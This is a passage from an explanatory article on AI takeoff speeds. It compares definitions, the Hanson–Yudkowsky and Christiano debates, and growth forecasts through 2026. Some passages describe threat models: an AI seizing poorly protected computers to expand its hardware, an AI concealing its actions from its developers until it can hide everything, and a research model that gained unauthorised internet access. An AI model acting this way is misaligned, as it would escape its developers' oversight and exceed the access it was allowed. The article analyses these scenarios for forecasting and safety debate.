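| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 10 months | 130% |

Even a "slow" takeoff therefore includes growth of 19% a year for four years, about five times the world economy's growth rate between 2000 and 2019.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for past cases that broke the rule and found two. World output seems to have doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, without any earlier doubling that took 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, probably without any earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. Both cases depend on very uncertain ancient data.

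Davidson's report compares each doubling time with the one before. It calls a takeoff fast if the doubling time suddenly falls to a quarter of the previous one or less, and slow if it never falls below half the previous one. The largest drop around the industrial revolution was by a factor of 2.7, from 223 years to 83, so it was not a fast takeoff by this measure, though not quite a slow one either.

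Some people expect neither a soft nor a hard takeoff. Output might never double within a year, even if AI became far more intelligent than people. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff" and suggests growth of about 30% a year as the dividing line.

### Smooth or sudden progress

Takeoffs also differ in whether AI suddenly rises above its earlier trend. The researcher Katja Grace measures the size of such a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. If chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year and a new program was suddenly 500 points above the trend, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large discontinuities seem rare in the history of technology.

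Writers who expect no such jump often call the takeoff "continuous". Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that they don't mean this in the mathematical sense, since even a hard takeoff could follow a continuous curve. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

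Whether a change counts as a discontinuity also depends on how the forecaster extends the trend. Someone who projected eighteenth-century economic growth forward at a constant rate would have been surprised by growth in the nineteenth, even though the economy had not jumped in any single year.

### One project or the whole economy

The oldest use of "hard takeoff" concerns whether one project gets far ahead of the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a single AI could improve so quickly that the rest of the world could no longer control it, a scenario widely known as "foom". Robin Hanson replied that no project, or small group of projects, was likely to get so far ahead of everyone else, though he thought AI could make the world economy double within months. Such a takeoff would be soft in this older sense but could still be fast by Christiano's rule.

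Some cases fall between one self-improving system and a whole economy that improves its own technology. The engineer Eric Drexler, for example, expects self-improvement to be spread across many specialised AI services that help people improve other services. Whether progress is broad or concentrated in one project matters because a project that gets far enough ahead might dominate everyone else. A fast takeoff makes this more likely, according to Davidson's report, because new methods have less time to spread. But even a very fast takeoff could be broad if several companies kept pace with each other.

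### Three invented histories

| | Steady acceleration | Sudden doubling | Quiet economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Output doubles in 20, 8, 4, 2 and then 1 year | 20-year doublings, then one of ten months | AI goes from human-level to far superhuman in a month; output hardly moves |
| Clock time (Bostrom) | Unknown | Unknown | On the border between fast and moderate |
| Growth (Christiano) | Slow | Fast | Neither |
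| Smoothness | Output speeds up in steps, AI unknown | Output jumps, AI unknown | AI probably jumps, output doesn't |
| Breadth | Growth is probably broad, control of AI unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Several entries are "unknown" because output figures don't measure how capable AI is or who controls it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast it changes the economy. These speeds can differ greatly if AI companies make rapid progress internally before they release anything.

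*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the sudden doubling doesn't require a sudden advance in AI. A steadily growing AI sector may be too small to noticeably affect total output until shortly before it dominates the economy. A reply to that post shows that this result depends on how fast the sector grows. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI's output adds to theirs.

| AI output multiplies each year by | First one-year doubling of total output | Growth over the previous four years | Christiano's rule |
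|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | from 200 to 400 | from 101 to 200 | Slow, if human output also grows slightly |
| 10 | from 112.5 to 225 | from 100 to 112.5 | Fast |

AI output grows exponentially in both rows, with no jump and no change in its growth rate. The takeoff is "fast" in the second row only because a small sector grows tenfold a year. Regulation could have a similar effect. If governments kept capable AI out of most workplaces for years and then let it in all at once, output would jump even though AI had improved gradually.

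When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the definition in 2021, Yudkowsky said he expected the economy to grow about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, so economic statistics would give no warning. He was willing to count the AI's later conversion of the solar system as a one-year doubling, which would make the takeoff fast under Christiano's rule.

Rapid growth could also follow a quiet month. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026) proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make per calendar year after AI has automated all their intellectual work. In the fast takeoff it describes, AI software improves enormously within months while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting AI then produces centuries'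 worth of inventions within months, weeks or days. If economic output doubled soon afterwards, the same takeoff would include both the quiet economy and the sudden doubling.

The clock-time definition is the most useful of the four for judging whether people could react in time, provided it includes specific milestones. Christiano's rule uses output, which governments already measure, but output may respond only after AI has become dangerous.

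### How fast and how soon

The speed of a takeoff is separate from its date, which people usually discuss as "timelines". Human-level AI could arrive next year and take 20 years to become far superhuman, or arrive in 50 years and take a week.

A slow takeoff can bring very powerful AI sooner than a fast one. Suppose superhuman AI needs 20 years of research at today's pace. If AI contributes nothing until the final month, superhuman AI arrives in about 20 years. If AI instead makes research twice as fast after 8 years and four times as fast after 12, the first 8 years bring 8 years' worth of progress and the next 4 bring another 8. The remaining 4 years' worth takes one year, so superhuman AI arrives after 13 years. This is about seven years earlier, although AI speeds up research over five years instead of one month.

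The comparison assumes that superhuman AI is equally hard to build in both cases. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually think powerful AI is harder to build, so they also expect it to have a large effect later. Planned Obsolescence also says that slower takeoffs probably go with later dates. Both claims can be true, because Christiano compares two possible routes to the same technology, while Yudkowsky compares people who disagree about how hard it is to build.

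Some writers want to replace "slow" because it sounds like "far in the future". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and warns that the word "slow" could make policymakers think they have more time than they do.

A reader replied that a smooth takeoff can also be very short. In the reader's example, the first AI able to transform the world needs 3 × 10^33 operations to train, and superintelligence needs 10^34, about three times as many. Companies might take decades to reach the first figure and one more year to reach the second. Progress would be smooth throughout, but the takeoff would last only a year.

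Another reader suggested stating the expected length, as in "a months-long takeoff". This is clearer than any of the paired terms, as long as the writer also says when the takeoff starts and ends.

### Takeoff as a growth curve

Steady exponential growth is not a takeoff if "takeoff" means a rise in the growth rate. Astral Codex Ten describes a world with no takeoff as one where past AI progress doesn't speed up future progress. By Bostrom's definition, though, even a constant growth rate can produce a takeoff. If AI's ability doubled every year on some suitable scale, it would be about 1,000 times human level ten years after reaching that level.

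A super-exponential takeoff can be smooth. If the steady acceleration in the first invented history continued as a hyperbola, output would double in 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, then in six months, three months and so on. The one-year doubling would end only a year before output became infinite. The takeoff would still be slow by Christiano's rule, because the four-year doubling would finish before the one-year doubling began.

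A minimum generation time or some other limit would stop the growth before then. But Ord points out that even a short stretch of a hyperbola can cover an enormous rise. In this example, output rises 16-fold in the 15 years up to the end of the one-year doubling, then another 16-fold in just over 11 months. A forecaster who had extended the hyperbola would see those months as part of the same smooth trend, while one who had expected output to keep doubling every year would see a large jump.

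## The arguments over which takeoff to expect

Most people on both sides of this debate expect AI to take over AI research eventually. They disagree mainly about how much each improvement will help produce the next and whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about both questions in 2008.

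### The return on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor produced an average of k new neutrons by splitting uranium atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

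For AI, k is the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expects k to be slightly above 1, as in the world economy, so that growth speeds up but people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky expects k to be far above 1 and the cycles to be short, because an AI could rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection kept improving the brains of human ancestors, and there is no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. Brains also grew even as their circuits became more efficient. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so the extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. If an undirected process could make such steady gains, he argues, an AI that used each gain to search for the next should improve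 faster and faster.

One objection is that human achievements don't measure the power of a single brain. People reached the Moon partly because language and writing let them build on each other's work, and learning to accumulate knowledge may be a one-time gain. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just begun to benefit from accumulating knowledge, since AI systems could copy themselves and share skills directly. Evolution is also an indirect guide to engineering, where different things may be hard. The estimates of r in earlier sections are more relevant. They range from well below 1 to almost 2, depending mostly on whether experiments need scarce compute.

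In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) also argued that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode. A gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely. However, the idea production function leaves more room for a gradual takeoff. With AI doing all the research on fixed hardware, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ and β differ by no more than 0.1, a thousandfold gain in efficiency changes the growth rate by at most a factor of two. If λ exceeds β by 0.39, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the same gain makes the growth rate about 15 times as high.

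Yudkowsky adds that better minds should bring higher returns than more minds, just as four chimpanzees can't replace one human. In Hanson's model, computer copies of human brains run the world economy, which doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky criticised the model for letting only the number of workers grow. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it negligible. Ord's point that nobody has properly modelled growing intelligence still applies. Growing intelligence could make a takeoff much faster than current models suggest, but no one can say by how much.

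### Bostrom's version

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the same question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom calls the point where the AI itself begins to supply most of the effort the crossover. If effort is proportional to intelligence from then on, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant. Growth is only linear if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, and hyperbolic if recalcitrance halves instead.

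Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on the speed of takeoff, it could fall abruptly if developers found the last missing insight when everything else was ready. An AI might also quickly learn from all the text people had written, or run on much more hardware as soon as someone paid for it.

According to the guide, the chapter's case for a faster takeoff is nevertheless weak. Extra text and hardware can each give a large boost only once, and *Superintelligence 6* notes that developers had probably used up both. The argument then depends on a huge increase in effort after the crossover. The ratio can't show that this increase will outweigh rising difficulty, especially since Bostrom gives no unit for measuring intelligence.

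### Thresholds that unlock many abilities

Human brains evolved for making stone tools and outwitting other people, but they can also do chemistry, nuclear physics and spacecraft design without having evolved a separate ability for each. Chimpanzees have similar brain anatomy and can do none of the three. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can produce many abilities together, and that AI might cross a similar threshold. In *Hard Takeoff* he called this only a light suggestion, because humans and chimpanzees had millions of years to accumulate many small differences.

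Christiano replies that chimpanzees were not selected for being good at technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful, so they should find the most valuable abilities early and improve them gradually. Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't matter what evolution selected for, because the human example proves that there are designs in which a small change brings very broad gains, and AI developers could come across one. The example does prove that such designs exist, but it gives little evidence about how likely companies are to reach one suddenly.

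AI has so far improved in many fields at once, but its ability varies widely between them. OpenAI's agents, for example, are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run and serve models. If a general threshold still lies ahead, crossing it should make many weak areas catch up at about the same time.

An AI's situation can also create a threshold. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants to act against its developers. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. A small improvement in concealment could then cause a sudden change in behaviour. This argument assumes that the AI has aims its developers would oppose, but it doesn't require a jump in ability or rely on the comparison with chimpanzees.

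### Hardware already in place

Yudkowsky's 2008 post describes an AI running on 1,000 processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. The AI then takes over poorly protected computers on the internet, or rents more. If 10,000 times as much computing power made its research only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five. Each new improvement would also run on far more hardware, which might be enough to start a self-sustaining acceleration. He contrasts the brains of human ancestors, which grew roughly fivefold over five million years, with an AI that expands onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

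He also thought existing processors had much more speed than anyone knew how to use. A neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, while a processor performs billions of steps. Once researchers learned how to write the right program, a medium-sized cluster might think far faster than a person.

The usual objection is that developers don't leave valuable hardware idle. This is fairly accurate today, since companies train their best models on enormous clusters and keep buying chips. An AI that already needs much of a company's hardware can't expand 5,000-fold in an afternoon.

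A different kind of surplus remains, however, because the chips that train a model can run many copies of it as soon as training ends. If a new model became good enough to replace human researchers, its developer would already have the hardware for a huge research staff, although the copies would still compete for chips to run experiments on.

### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson mainly objects to the idea that one small project could overtake the world. In the 2008 debate he imagined UberTool, a company that secretly improves a set of tools, uses them to make better tools, and eventually dominates most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in this way. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive than others, and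 it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered in the debate that what matters is how directly a competitor's output improves its own ability to compete. Engelbart's tools helped his team but didn't improve its members' brains, whereas a self-improving AI would change the system that does the research.

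Hanson returned to the question on his blog Overcoming Bias after reading Bostrom's book in 2014. He described intelligence as the average ability to do many mental tasks, each of which needs many well-developed modules. A project trying to get better at everything would therefore have to improve thousands of modules. It would also compete with the rest of the world, which is trying to do the same and can sell its improvements to pay for more research. If better software speeds up research almost as much outside the project as inside it, the project gains little advantage. Hanson compared the idea of one superintelligent machine to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" alone.

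In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson said he expected an insight in one area of intelligence to have limited reach. He compared this to Google's advances in software, which gave it a large advantage in its own industry but not over every other company in the world.

Whether a lead grows also depends on how easily others can copy it. Early humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to them, but China could grow faster than richer countries by importing their knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks returns on AI research could be so high that a seven-day lead would become decisive before a competitor caught up. He conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing improvements, which made Hanson's view more plausible to him.

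Some of Hanson's supporting claims have not held up. He thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference, but the transformer did so in large training runs. Companies also train a single model to do many kinds of work instead of building thousands of separate modules by hand. His central claim has held up better, because no project has overtaken the rest of the world, and even Claude Mythos Preview was roughly on the industry's trend.

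Secrecy could still let one developer pull ahead. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report to avoid helping other developers, which is closer to the behavior of UberTool, an imagined company that keeps its improvements to itself, than to Hanson's market in shared innovations.

### Christiano's case for gradual improvement

Christiano argues that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, and that a cruder version of extremely powerful AI would still have a large effect. An AI that is fairly good at improving AI should therefore come before one that is very good at it. By the time AI can do all the research, it will already have been speeding research up for a while, so progress will continue from the pace that people and AI had reached together.

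Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* supports this with British economic output, which rose fairly smoothly through the industrial revolution. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the pattern.

Yudkowsky accepts that cruder versions of a technology come first, but not that they have nearly as much effect. He points out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled 10% as many transactions a year earlier. Regulation could also keep a moderately capable AI from changing the economy. Faster vaccine design, for example, achieves little if approval takes just as long. The cruder versions might also come only a month or an hour earlier. Two almost identical nuclear reactors can behave very differently, since a chain reaction dies down if k, the neutron multiplication factor, is 0.999 but keeps growing if k is 1.001.

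The reactor comparison gives only limited support for a sudden takeoff, because growth just above the threshold starts slowly, as it did in Chicago. Growth is abrupt only if k rises well above 1 and each cycle stays short. Christiano also doubts that a takeoff will start when k reaches 1. He thinks returns to AI research may pass that threshold long before the takeoff, while AI still does too little of the work for anyone to notice.

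Some researchers who share much of Yudkowsky's outlook replied that recursive self-improvement isn't essential to their view. They argued that scientific understanding often "clicks", and that an AI able to do one science well could probably do the others, so several fields might take off together. Christiano's case is strongest for progress that comes from many measurable improvements, and weakest if the decisive ability is all-or-nothing.

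### What the numerical forecasts depend on

Davidson and Houlden estimate that if AI took over all AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. They measure a year of progress by the recent overall pace, which includes gains from extra compute. If software normally supplies 70% of that progress, software would have to improve on average about 4.3 times as fast as usual to produce three years of progress in one year, and about 14 times as fast to produce ten.

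Four inputs drive the result, as Davidson and Houlden set it out:

- how much AI speeds up software research when it first takes over
- the returns to research effort, r
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits
- how much extra progress comes from adding more researchers in parallel

A large initial speed-up can produce three years of progress in one year even if r is below 1. Fitting ten years of progress into one usually also requires sustained acceleration and enough room for software to improve. If software reached its limits after the equivalent of five years of progress, ten would be impossible whatever the value of r.

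A million-fold gain in efficiency would make AI researchers faster and more capable as well as more numerous. Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's estimate that it might turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. The new researchers would also surpass top human experts by about three times as much as those experts surpass typical ones.

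Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a rough calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. Their estimate of software's limits is especially speculative, since it relies on interviews about how far efficiency could exceed the brain's. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of their work, one of them accepted as fair the criticism that the range was much too narrow and that very dramatic explosions deserved more probability. But the compute needed for experiments might make such explosions less likely by lowering both r and the initial speed-up.

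AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted AI with superhuman coding ability in 2027 and general superintelligence in 2028. Its takeoff forecast estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divides that time by how much AI speeds up research at that stage. If people needed ten years for a step and AI made research 25 times as fast, the step would take about five months. The forecast's accuracy depends on both numbers, which are guesses about research that nobody has done yet.

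In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model*, which predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before then. In the new model, AI automates coding first, then research taste (the skill of choosing which experiments to run), before an intelligence explosion.

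A later date for automated coding shows how strongly the forecast depends on how much AI helps while people still do part of the research, but it doesn't mean that the takeoff afterward will be slower. METR has since tried to measure how much AI helps with research at Anthropic.

### The record to late 2026

Measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI indicate that AI has sped up AI research gradually before automating it, as Christiano argued it would. This counts against versions of the hard takeoff in which AI contributes almost nothing until one breakthrough makes it a superhuman researcher.

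In 2022 Christiano also predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and most likely about $1 trillion. This prediction is harder to check, because even $1 trillion is only about 1% of world output, and national productivity statistics are too noisy to show whether AI has added that much.

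The record of gradual progress doesn't settle what happens near full automation. Suppose AI takes over another 5% of research tasks each month, its labour is unlimited, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. Research can then speed up by at most a factor of 1 divided by the share of tasks left to people.

| Months from the start | Tasks automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
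|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 times |
| 4 | 70% | 3.3 times |
| 8 | 90% | 10 times |
| 9 | 95% | 20 times |
| 9.8 | 99% | 100 times |

Automation proceeds steadily here, but the speed-up is gentle for the first four months and mostly comes in the last two. The last tasks may well take much longer to automate than the first, and a shortage of chips could hold the speed-up far below these ceilings. Either would make the final rise less steep. But Christiano's argument guarantees only that a fairly good AI researcher comes before a very good one, and the second could follow soon after the first.

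### When the physical world changes

Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that many disputes about takeoff are really about how long AI will need to transform physical technology. Two people who expect AI to automate all intellectual work in science by 2028 can still disagree about almost everything that follows. One may expect centuries' worth of inventions within months. The other may expect the feedback to become strong only once machines can also build the chips, power plants and factories that AI needs, which would take years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, only slightly faster research or enough extra help to prevent stagnation.

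People who expect advanced AI at about the same time disagree about its dangers because they expect different takeoffs. If a six-month lead in AI produced a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on all the others. If laboratories and factories took years to turn new ideas into machines, its rivals would have time to respond.

Yudkowsky's original scenario has a very short physical stage. An AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that can deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but no such machines followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he imagined a general intelligence planning every step, and AlphaFold 2 had only one narrow skill. But it does show that solving a hard scientific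 problem can leave most of the practical work undone.

### Pace as a choice

For simplicity, Yudkowsky assumed that nobody would deliberately hold back the AI's growth. Developers can hold it back, at least while they control the computers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since resumed frontier training without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

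An 11-day pause hardly changes a trend that runs over years. If AI were improving ten times as fast as it does now, however, the same pause would delay almost four months' worth of progress at today's pace. Stopping quickly would then matter more, but developers would have less time to notice that they should stop. A pause by one company also does little to slow the industry if its competitors carry on.

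Cotra's case for slowing down depends on how fast the physical stage would be. If AI would otherwise bring the technology of 2100 and, soon after, that of 2200, an extra year or two between them would give people time to adapt to the first. If AI only speeds up ordinary research a little, the same delay would mostly postpone useful inventions.
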